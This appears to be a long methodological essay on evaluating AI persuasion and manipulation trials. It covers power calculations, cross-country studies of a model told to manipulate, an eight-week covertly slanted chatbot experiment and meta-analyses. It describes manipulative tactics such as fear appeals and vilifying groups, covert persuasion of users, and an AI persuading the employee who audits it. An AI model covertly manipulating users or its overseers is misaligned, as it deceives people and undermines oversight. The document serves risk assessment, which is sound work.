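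Correcting for multiple outcomes makes real dangers harder to detect in safety trials. A Bonferroni correction for twelve outcomes reduces a test's power from 80% to about 47%. A developer can avoid much of this loss by choosing one main outcome in advance. It can also require evidence, for every outcome, that the model's effect is below a fixed limit. That rule needs no correction because one dangerous outcome is enough to keep the model from passing.

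These corrections work only if researchers count all their tests. A team that checks its data after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive even with a single outcome. Choosing between analyses after seeing the data also makes false positives more likely, and nobody can say how many tests to correct for. Researchers who preregistered a plan can still depart from it openly. Röttger and colleagues had planned to measure how heavily writers edited AI text, but edits were so rare that the team recorded only whether any occurred. They disclosed the change and published the planned analysis too.

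### Power calculated after the result

When a trial finds no significant effect, researchers sometimes calculate its power by treating the observed effect as the true one. This "observed power" looks like a check on whether the trial was large enough, but it only restates the p-value. If z is the estimate divided by its standard error, then:

observed power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − z) + Φ(−1.96 − z)

The p-value depends only on the size of z too, so each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power, whatever the sample size:

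| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 80% |

A non-significant result always has an observed power of about 50% or less. Researchers can't use low observed power to argue that the trial was too small to detect a real effect, because a huge trial with the same p-value would have the same observed power.

Power is informative when the effect size used to calculate it comes from outside the data. Frantzi and colleagues report that their final sample of 616 people gave them power above 99%. They don't state the effect size they used, but that sample would give roughly that power for the effect they had planned to detect. They may have redone their original calculation with the larger sample, which would be legitimate.

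After a trial, a confidence interval is more useful than a power calculation. Suppose a chatbot trial estimates an effect of 2 points with a standard error of 2.5. The observed power is 13%, but that doesn't show how large the effect might be. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 7 points, so a developer that considers 6 points dangerous can't yet rule out an effect that large.

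## Do trial results carry over to other settings and to everyday use?

A large, well-run trial can still be a poor guide to a model's effects in other settings. Participants discuss a topic the researchers picked, with a chatbot they have agreed to talk to. Developers and regulators need to know how the model affects people on other topics and how it affects other people, including those who never meant to discuss the topic.

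### One model, three subjects, three countries

The broadest test of whether results carry over is a set of nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, who tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. They split participants about equally among a version of the model told to manipulate, a version given a goal but no instruction to manipulate and told not to deceive, and one-sided flashcards. The studies therefore measure the model's effect beyond that of one-sided flashcards.

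After rating a policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask for a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask for a health adviser or give up bonus money for a trial supply. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

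The table gives the share of flashcard readers who showed each outcome, and each version's odds ratio against the cards, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Subject and outcome | Flashcards | Told to manipulate | Given only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, belief strengthened | 47% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy, belief flipped | 31% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Policy, petition | 34% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
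| Policy, donation | 12% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance, belief strengthened | 17% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance, belief flipped | 35% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance, adviser | 17% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance, bonus staked | 52% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health, belief strengthened | 58% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
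| Health, belief flipped | 46% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health, adviser | 20% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health, trial supply | 10% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Going by the odds ratios, the manipulative version was very effective at strengthening beliefs about investments and ineffective at strengthening beliefs about supplements. Yet it strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of eligible people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratios differ so much because the cards used for comparison strengthened very few beliefs in finance and many in health. Every arm included some persuasion, so we can't tell how many people's beliefs would have shifted anyway.

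The version given only a goal strengthened health beliefs 50% of the time, compared with 58% for the cards. This is probably partly because the focus-group cards were unusually persuasive, but the model also seems to have performed badly. Participants rated this version's knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, against 4.3 for policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to its instructions.

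The model changed people's actions less than their beliefs. Even in finance, where it had its largest effects on belief, it didn't significantly increase requests for an adviser. It led more people to stake their bonus, but that measure counts anyone who backed their own final strategy, which could include people who had rejected the model's advice.

Every outcome in every topic also differed between countries. India differed from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries were usually alike. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health, but their beliefs strengthened less. These comparisons pool the study's arms, so they show only that Indian participants responded differently to the study as a whole. The model's advantage over the cards could still be the same in every country. The materials also differed, and one of the Indian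 policies, for example, was a reform of farm subsidies.

The study's best-known finding is that frequent manipulation doesn't reliably bring success. In the policy studies, the version told to manipulate used far more manipulative tactics but was not significantly more successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while vilifying other groups and raising doubts about people's surroundings were associated with more. No tactic predicted whether people acted. These findings about individual tactics are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear with people who were already resisting.

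The researchers analysed tactics only in the policy conversations, not in finance or health, where the instruction to manipulate significantly improved three of the four belief outcomes. The finding that tactic frequency doesn't predict success therefore comes from one subject, a weakness it shares with the effect sizes. The counts also depend on the listener. When another AI played the participant, the manipulative version used its tactics in 64.5% of responses, about twice the rate with real people.

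### A rating based on one country and one topic

If a developer set its alert threshold at an odds ratio of 3 for belief change, Gemini 3 Pro would exceed it in the finance studies but fall well below it in the policy and health studies. If the developer tested only one topic, its choice of topic would determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

The highest odds ratio in the finance studies, 4.76, is well above the maximum of 3.6 that Google DeepMind reported for the same model. The samples differ, but a reported maximum is only the largest effect among the settings tested. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company acknowledges that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another, and says it is still working out how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Its 610-person trial of Gemini 3 Pro recruited only in Britain.

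A developer should choose the topics before the trial, according to where manipulation could do the most damage, and publish a result for each. Averaging the results would hide the one for finance. Judging the model by the topic with the highest estimate is safer, but the highest of several estimates tends to be too high by chance, so that topic should be tested again. Adding a trial arm without persuasion would also keep the ranking from depending on whether a set of cards was strong or weak.

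### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Even a trial that covered every subject and country could leave out the fact that people choose what they talk about in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that included this choice. It gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. In one arm, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second arm used an unmodified chatbot. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

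Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues equate these effects with shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people on each side of a yes-or-no question about the policy.

If the arms were equal in size, nobody dropped out and first ratings explained half of the variance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.09 for covert persuasion and from about 0.30 to 0.42 for the open conversation. The covert effect could then be zero or nearly three times the estimate, but it would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

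The two figures answer different questions. The 0.36 is the effect of a conversation that the researchers arranged. The 0.034 is an average over everyone with the slanted chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy or who took their questions to another chatbot:

average effect = share of people who met the covert arguments × average effect on those people

Several very different situations would produce the same average:

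| Share who met the arguments | Effect on them, in standard deviations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |

In the first row, covert arguments work about as well as an open conversation, but few people encounter them. An operator could then do much more harm by having the chatbot raise the topic unprompted. In the last row, the arguments reach everyone but barely work, perhaps because a chatbot has to argue gently to avoid notice. More exposure would help the operator much less there.

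The third arm doesn't show which row is closest to the truth, because its conversation was both openly persuasive and guaranteed to happen. Openness is unlikely to explain its larger effect. When Costello and colleagues told participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference well within chance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's instructions halved its effect. So the covert chatbot probably did worse because its arguments were rarer or milder. A fourth arm in which people were asked to discuss the policy once with the covert chatbot could have separated these two explanations.

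Timing may also have favoured the open conversation, since it came after the eight weeks, while some covert arguments could have had weeks to fade. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because if only 40% of the open conversation's effect had lasted, it would still have been about four times the covert effect.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion is well supported for a general assistant that a company has quietly slanted on one policy. Kalla is also hard to dismiss as a habitual sceptic of AI persuasion, because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments, with a combined sample of 19,145, that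 models persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements did.

Chatbots may persuade people even less in ordinary use, since most have no instruction to argue for anything. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that telling a model to argue for a side sharply increased its persuasive effect. Informational conversations without that instruction had no detectable effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand would matter.

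Anyone who wants to persuade people openly has to get them to talk. David Rand, who worked on the election experiments in three countries, calls this a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to its chatbot. At that rate, if the campaign texted 100,000 people, 1,700 would reply. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the one in the eight-week experiment, about 360 people would change their answer on a policy. If 40% of that effect lasted a month, about 140 would still hold the new view.

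The technology can still be useful when few people reply, because the texts are cheap. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps, and compares the cost of both with ordinary campaigning. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the paper puts the cost of one persuaded voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. That saving is real but hardly enough to transform campaigning.

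The larger weakness in the conclusion is that several routes to harm don't depend on a chatbot ambushing its users.

Someone who asks a chatbot how to invest their savings is already paying attention to it. The finance studies by Akbulut and colleagues are closer to this situation than a covert political campaign is. Misleading conversations might also make it easier to mislead the same people again. When Costello and colleagues had models promote conspiracy theories, participants reported more trust in AI afterwards than those whose model had argued against the theories. But promoting the theories had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, so the damage might not spread far.

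A person may confide in a companion chatbot for years and rely on its advice as they would a friend's. Neither a ten-minute chat nor eight weeks with a research chatbot reproduces that relationship well. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need study. These trials don't show whether the effects would be larger in those settings.

Even a small average effect can be enough for an attacker who needs only a few victims. If a chatbot persuades 1 person in 100 to send money, a scammer who reaches 10,000 people gets about 100 payments. An AI might also try to persuade the employee who audits it, and that employee can't close the chat, because reading the model's arguments is part of the job. A trial's arranged conversation is realistic in this case, although panel members rating public policies are not trained auditors.

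Suppose 30% of voters use a slanted chatbot, half of those users oppose the side it favors, and 1% of those opponents switch their vote. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.3 points, which could decide a very close election. But the experiment found a 1-point change in opinion on a policy, and votes are harder to change. The true effect may also be zero. To detect a 1-point effect reliably, a trial would need about 20,000 people per arm, even if initial ratings explained half of the variance.

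**Actions other than voting.** *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour as well as attitudes. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) found effects on spending too, in a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom discussed inflation with an AI for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budget, and the AI usually advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A trial that tested only their understanding would have missed the effect. The AI was meant to help, so the result shows that conversations can change behaviour, but doesn't show that manipulation would.

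Survey experiments probably overstate how much a covertly slanted assistant would shift public opinion. But the eight-week experiment gives little reason to discount their results for a chatbot that people consult about money, or for one that deals with a few important targets.

### How long do the effects last?

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate every month, about a hundredth of one percent would remain after ten months. In the 2026 trials against expert persuaders, however, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after roughly ten months. The trials used different models and people, and the 15% figure is imprecise, but the comparison suggests that most of the effect's decline happens early and a small part of the effect lasts.

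*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their views, even when the AI had instructions to strengthen those views. The effects persisted for up to 21 days. In the election experiments, however, a chatbot on the voter's own side strengthened their support, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The results may differ because the first study measured confidence, while the election experiments measured candidate preference.

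How long persuasion needs to last depends on the harm. A scam only has to work until the victim has paid. An election campaign could contact voters in the last week, or keep contacting them, but a lasting change in a country's politics would have to survive months of news and argument. A follow-up after one month is therefore useful for some decisions but irrelevant to others.

### Where is all the AI persuasion?

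In the autumn of 2026, several writers asked why AI had had so little visible effect on the world when it beats expert persuaders in trials. Simon argued that attention was the bottleneck and that being persuasive was the easy part. Writing for the research group Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thought that AI probably didn't yet outperform professionals outside the lab. Linch defined persuasion much more broadly than most trials allow, to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole society believes.

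Tadepalli made the strongest case that trial results don't carry over to everyday use after the American midterm elections, calling the trials "easy-mode persuasion". Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argued that the Republicans should have beaten their polls if the advertisements had worked. Tadepalli also pointed to OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact.

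The election result is weak evidence. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and an error that large would hide a one-point gain from AI. The advertisements were also one-way messages, while the most impressive trial results come from conversations. The text-message chatbots are a closer match, but their low reply rate is a serious reason to doubt that they would produce trial-sized effects across an electorate. Still, 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, far longer than a typical trial conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were using these texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

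The five influence operations are too few to show much. Five failures in a random sample would be compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level, and this sample was not random, because OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught. The report also dates from 2024, before the models that beat debaters and canvassers existed.

AI persuasion has apparently succeeded at least once outside the lab. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, researchers covertly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. The comments changed more minds than human ones did, according to Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade*. This is some evidence that trial results carry over to everyday use, since the people persuaded didn't know they were in an experiment. But people go to r/ChangeMyView to have their views challenged, so the result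 may not hold in other settings.

The absence of known cases is strong evidence that AI persuasion has not succeeded only if a success would be easy to notice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some campaign has used AI to change a large number of minds. If outsiders would notice such a campaign 90% of the time, finding none should lower the estimate to 9%. If they would notice it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44%. A landslide election win produced by chatbots would be hard to miss, but a slanted assistant that moved opinion by a point, or a chatbot that talked one official into a bad decision, could easily go unnoticed.

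Tadepalli's evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that AI is already swinging elections by large margins, but much less against small or targeted effects. It also covers only how people used AI up to November 2026. A developer deciding whether to release a more capable model has to consider uses that nobody has tried, which have no record of failure.

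## What can be learned by pooling the trials?

Each trial covers only a few models, topics and groups of people, so it makes sense to combine them. Researchers usually do this with a meta-analysis, which calculates a weighted average of the trials' results. With enough trials the average can be very precise, but it is still a poor guide to how persuasive AI will be in a new setting if persuasiveness varies widely between settings.

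### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The simplest meta-analysis assumes that every trial measures the same true effect and that the estimates differ only by chance. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ s², where s is its standard error, so a trial with a standard error of 1 point counts nine times as much as one with a standard error of 3.

Persuasion trials clearly don't all measure the same effect. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, beat the flashcards by much more in finance than in health. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for such differences by assuming that the true effects scatter around an average, usually in a bell curve. Their variance is τ², where τ is the same typical distance from the average as in the shrinkage formula. The calculation becomes:

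weight = 1 ÷ (s² + τ²)

pooled average = sum of (weight × estimate) ÷ sum of the weights

standard error of the average = 1 ÷ √(sum of the weights)

If τ is much larger than the standard errors, all the trials get similar weights, because even a very large trial measures the effect in only one setting.

Reviewers estimate τ² from how much more the estimates vary than chance would make them. They first measure each estimate's distance from the simple weighted average in standard errors, square these distances and add them up to get Q. If k trials all measured the same effect, Q would be about k − 1. The share of the variation that chance doesn't explain is then:

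I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q

A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study probably lies:

prediction interval = pooled average ± t × √(τ² + standard error of the average²)

The multiplier t is about 2 when there are many studies and larger when there are few.

Suppose ten teams run the invented chatbot trial on ten different topics. Each team puts 450 people in each arm and adjusts for their first ratings, which gives a standard error of 1 point. Their estimates are 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 points, which average 5. Q is 102, whereas chance alone would give about 9, and I² is 91%. The variance of the ten estimates is 11.3, of which chance accounts for 1, so τ² is 10.3 and τ is 3.2 points.

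| | 10 trials | 100 trials with the same scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 5 | 5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 2.9 to 7.1 | 4.3 to 5.7 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new topic | −2.8 to 12.8 | −1.4 to 11.4 |

Even after 100 trials, the chatbot's effect on the next topic could be zero or more than twice the average. Larger trials would help even less than more trials. If the ten teams had recruited 100 times as many people and got the same ten estimates, the prediction interval would be slightly wider, from about −3.1 to 13.1, because chance would explain less of the variation among the estimates.

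I² is the share of the variation in results that comes from true differences between the trials' effects rather than from chance, so it doesn't show how large those differences are. With only 18 people per arm, each trial's standard error would be 5 points, and the same τ of 3.2 would give an I² of about 29%. The true effects would vary just as much, but chance would account for more of the variation in results.

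### AI against people in seven papers

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled experiments that compared AI with human persuaders or human-written messages. They kept seven papers out of 112 records, giving 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants.

| Subject | Model | Format | Outcome | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | Whether people complied | 708 |
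| Politics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | Change in attitude | 8,411 |
| Political debates | GPT-4 | Conversation | Change in attitude | 600 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Single message | Policy support, intentions | 734 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Single message | Agreement | 4,116 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3 | Single message | Rated effectiveness of the message | 1,245 |
| Policy issues | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | Policy support | 1,608 |

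Hedges' g expresses the difference in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the AI was more persuasive. The pooled average Hedges' g was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093, and I² was 76%.

The article gives no prediction interval, but its figures are enough to estimate one. If each comparison had two equal groups, the variance of its estimate was about 4 divided by the number of people. Combined with an I² of 76%, those variances imply a τ of about 0.10. They also give a standard error of 0.036 for the average, which matches the published confidence interval. With 12 comparisons, t is 2.23, and the unrounded average is about 0.023:

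0.023 ± 2.23 × √(0.10² + 0.036²) = −0.21 to 0.26

On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI in a new, similar study could therefore be anywhere from 5 points less persuasive than people to 6 points more persuasive. The true range may be wider, because 12 comparisons give only a rough estimate of τ and most of them come from papers that supplied more than one. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI had an 8.2-point lead over ordinary people, which would be about 0.33 standard deviations on this scale and outside the interval.

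Small studies tended to favour the AI (Egger's test, p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, and attributed the asymmetry largely to one small study, the debates with a personalised GPT-4. The comparisons are too few and too varied for either test to be conclusive. Random-effects weighting also increases the influence of small trials, and so of any exaggeration in their results. By the same calculation as above, the debates supplied 3% of the participants but about 11% of the weight.

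The average seems fairly stable. Hölbling and colleagues found an average of 0.046 in the nine comparisons from peer-reviewed papers. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, an earlier version of the review, covered eight papers and 20,184 people and found an average of 0.01.

### Can the review explain why the results differ?

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the AI's advantage depended on the AI model, the format or the subject. None of the three made a significant difference when tested separately. When they put all three into one statistical analysis, several differences became significant and together the three factors explained 82% of the variance between studies.

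That statistical model fits six coefficients to twelve estimates. Those estimates cover only seven combinations of model family, format and subject, one for each paper, so the statistical model would fit closely even if its coefficients described nothing real.

Some of the results are hard to believe. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 appear 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than GPT-4, relative to people. For the quiz experiment, the coefficients sum to 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.07, a slight advantage for humans, although Claude was more persuasive than the humans in that experiment. The starting value of 0.442 is the estimate for a conversation with GPT-4 about health, which none of the seven papers tested.

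Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be overfitted, fitting chance features of this dataset, but still conclude that AI's success depends strongly on how people use it. That conclusion is plausible, though the trials across finance, health and policy support it better than this analysis does. All five comparisons with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages and all three with Claude used conversations, so the review can barely separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format.

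### What "no average difference" means

The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and people in these studies is probably small. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.08, so it would pass an equivalence test with the margin of 0.15 standard deviations that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used. But AI and people could still differ in a particular setting. If AI is 0.2 standard deviations better at one task and 0.2 worse at another, the average is zero, but someone who wants to misuse AI can choose the first task.

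The average also depends on which people the AI competed with. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, one of the seven papers, compared AI messages with messages written by laypeople, and acknowledges that professional campaigners might write better ones. Other papers used campaign advertisements or people with a financial incentive to persuade. The average of these comparisons therefore doesn't show how AI compares with a typical human.

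The outcome measures are just as mixed. Only the quiz measured what people did, and the vaccination paper measured only how effective a message seemed. Where a paper reported several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but this didn't help where a paper had measured no such change.

A difference of zero between AI and human persuaders also wouldn't show that AI is safe. The difference would be zero whether both changed many people's minds or neither changed any, and a chatbot that only matches a skilled human could still hold millions of conversations at once.

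Finally, the review covers only old models. Its search ended on 22 May 2025, and the newest model it included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nearly half of its participants came from a paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. When Chen and colleagues ran similar trials later in 2025, newer models were more persuasive than such advertisements. The review therefore can't show how current models compare with people.

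### Wide prediction intervals are normal in persuasion research

Persuasion between people is similarly hard to predict. Thirty meta-analyses of message design, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 people, compared choices such as stories or statistics, and humour or seriousness. In the median meta-analysis, the average difference was a correlation of 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A typical prediction interval for a new study ran from about −0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations, and 28 of the 30 intervals included both positive and negative values, so the kind of message that was better on average could well do worse in the next study.

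Comparing similar studies helped surprisingly little. When reviewers looked only at studies that shared two features, such as an audience with little interest in the topic and a satirical style of humour, 99% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. Researchers may not have found the features that matter. Until they do, the result of a new AI trial on an untested subject could easily contradict the average of earlier ones, even if every trial was run correctly.

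### Are there newer meta-analyses?

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out a whole meta-analysis. The authors used it to compare how persuasive AI messages are with how persuasive human or other non-AI messages are. It pooled 20 estimates from eight studies and found an average effect of 0.143 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226). The I² was 88%. If the estimates had roughly equal weights, the prediction interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.53.

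Taherinezhad and colleagues call the new average broadly similar to the earlier one of 0.02, because the difference of 0.12 is within the tolerance of 0.20 that other researchers have used for reanalyses. That tolerance is too generous here, because on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points it equals 5 points, more than the AI's lead over elite debaters. The new average also changes the conclusion from no significant difference to a significant advantage for AI.

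The higher figure doesn't show that AI has improved. The system searched for papers up to July 2026, but 13 of its 20 estimates come from versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested is DeepSeek v3. It found five of the seven papers in the earlier review and added three others, one of which measured whether people preferred AI messages rather than whether the messages persuaded them. Two of the system's developers also worked on the earlier review, so the two reviews aren't independent.

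Other large reviews address different questions. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 people and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but their AI communicators included robot journalists and virtual assistants. A review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, described in the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, covers 33,801 people and examines how AI-generated misinformation affects their ability to judge information.

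### Pooling people instead of published averages

Reviewers who work only from published averages must accept each team's choice of outcome and analysis. If they have each participant's data, they can define the outcome the same way in every trial, adjust for participants' initial ratings and handle dropout consistently.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* pools two studies of warnings about AI. The researchers ran the same regression in both, then converted each effect into a percentage reduction in persuasion because the studies measured different outcomes. They also accounted for several warnings sharing a control group. If that group's ratings are unusual, every comparison with it is wrong in the same direction.

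Collecting such data takes a lot of work, and participants must have agreed to let researchers share it. Academics don't always supply even much simpler figures. When Hölbling and colleagues requested missing statistics for four papers, they didn't receive enough information and had to exclude all four. Developers would probably be even more reluctant. Even complete participant data can't correct a biased question or reveal a trial that nobody disclosed.

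### Shared procedures and baselines

Teams can make their results easier to combine by agreeing on a procedure before they start. Hackenburg and colleagues did this within their own project, using the same ten issues and the same neutral chat as a baseline in their first three trials against human persuaders. This let them pool the participants in one analysis, and they found no meaningful variation between the trials beyond chance.

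Pooling trials that share a procedure makes the estimate for that procedure more reliable, but the agreement between them is much weaker evidence that the AI would have the same lead over the baseline elsewhere. Three trials that use the same topics, typed conversations and recruitment panel should produce similar results. To learn how much the effect varies, researchers would have to deliberately change the topics, countries and formats while keeping the baseline fixed. Sharing a procedure also repeats its flaws in every trial and requires teams to give up designs they might prefer.

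A missing baseline left Chen and colleagues unsure how much more persuasive AI models were than a human campaign video about the minimum wage. In their first trial, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they used its effect from their earlier study, where it had changed the answers of a net 9.7% of people. When they reweighted that study's participants to match the new sample on ten characteristics, the figure fell to 5.9%. The AI models' average effect was 13.6%, so their lead over the video was either 3.9 or 7.7 percentage points. Running the human arm again would have avoided the need for reweighting, which can't correct for characteristics that nobody measured or for events that changed opinion between the two studies.

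### Testing many models in one trial

The cleanest way to compare models is to randomly assign participants to them within one trial, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. Such a trial can also reveal differences between models that would look like contradictory findings if each team tested only one model.

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to persuade with information made them more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction to four models and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the other three models did slightly better with it. If one team had tested only GPT-4.1 and another only Claude, a reviewer might have blamed the difference on the participants or the topics rather than the models.

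The main drawback is the number of people needed. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* recruited 25,982 Americans to test 24 models, a human-written message and a control condition. An equal split would put about 1,000 people in each condition. Without using participants' first ratings, an analysis could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.125 standard deviations between two models, but many successive models probably differ by less.

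Testing more models doesn't make up for testing too few topics, either. In their second trial, Chen and colleagues tested four models, three of them new, on two issues. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pooled effect of 19.3 percentage points. The standard error was large, at 12.1 points, because the effect depended heavily on which side the model argued. The models ranked similarly on both issues, so the trial is better evidence of which model is most persuasive than of how persuasive any of them would be on a third issue.

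### Predicting persuasiveness from size, ability or release date

A meta-analysis can include a feature of the model as a predictor:

expected effect = a + b × predictor

If b were well established, a developer could forecast a model's persuasive effect before testing it. The study of 24 models used the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), so b was the gain from multiplying that number by a fixed factor. The study's main result was that each further increase in size adds less.

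A new model's size is a weak guide to its persuasiveness, however, because developers can make a model more persuasive without enlarging it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* that post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

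A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its persuasiveness either. Chen and colleagues note that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, which is about twice the score of OpenAI's slightly older o3. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both of their trials.

Release date is easy to look up, but a trend over time can reflect anything else that changed in the same period. When Hölbling and colleagues added studies to their average in order of date, the average moved from favouring humans towards no difference between humans and AI. They point out that newer studies also used conversations and personalisation more often, so the trend may not come from better models.

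These predictors take almost no effort to record and could help a developer decide which models to test first. They are too unreliable to replace a trial, especially for a model trained differently from its predecessors.

### Reviews that update themselves

By the time a conventional review appears, developers may have replaced every model it covers. A living review adds new studies as they come out. Automation has made the routine work faster and cheaper. One run of the system by Taherinezhad and colleagues took half an hour and cost about $1.50, whereas a systematic review by hand often takes more than a thousand hours. But people still have to decide which outcomes and comparisons belong together, and check what the system has included.

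Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a living review of whether people perform tasks better with AI than without it. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 estimates from 420 papers. The average benefit was 0.53 standard deviations. Adding hundreds of papers had made that average precise (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but the studies still disagreed (I² = 93%).

Automated updates can also repeat mistakes on a large scale. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage and used a second AI model for wider checks, but they acknowledge that different models may make the same errors. Their review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, a rule that would delay results on AI persuasion until many of the models tested were out of date. Accepting preprints would be faster but would require more checking. If reviewers test for significance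 after every update, they raise the chance of a false positive, as researchers do when they test a trial's data after each batch of participants.

A living review also depends on what developers publish. For example, reviewers can't include Google DeepMind's maximum odds ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a meta-analysis without a standard error or the number of participants.

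## How should the evidence decide whether a threshold is crossed?

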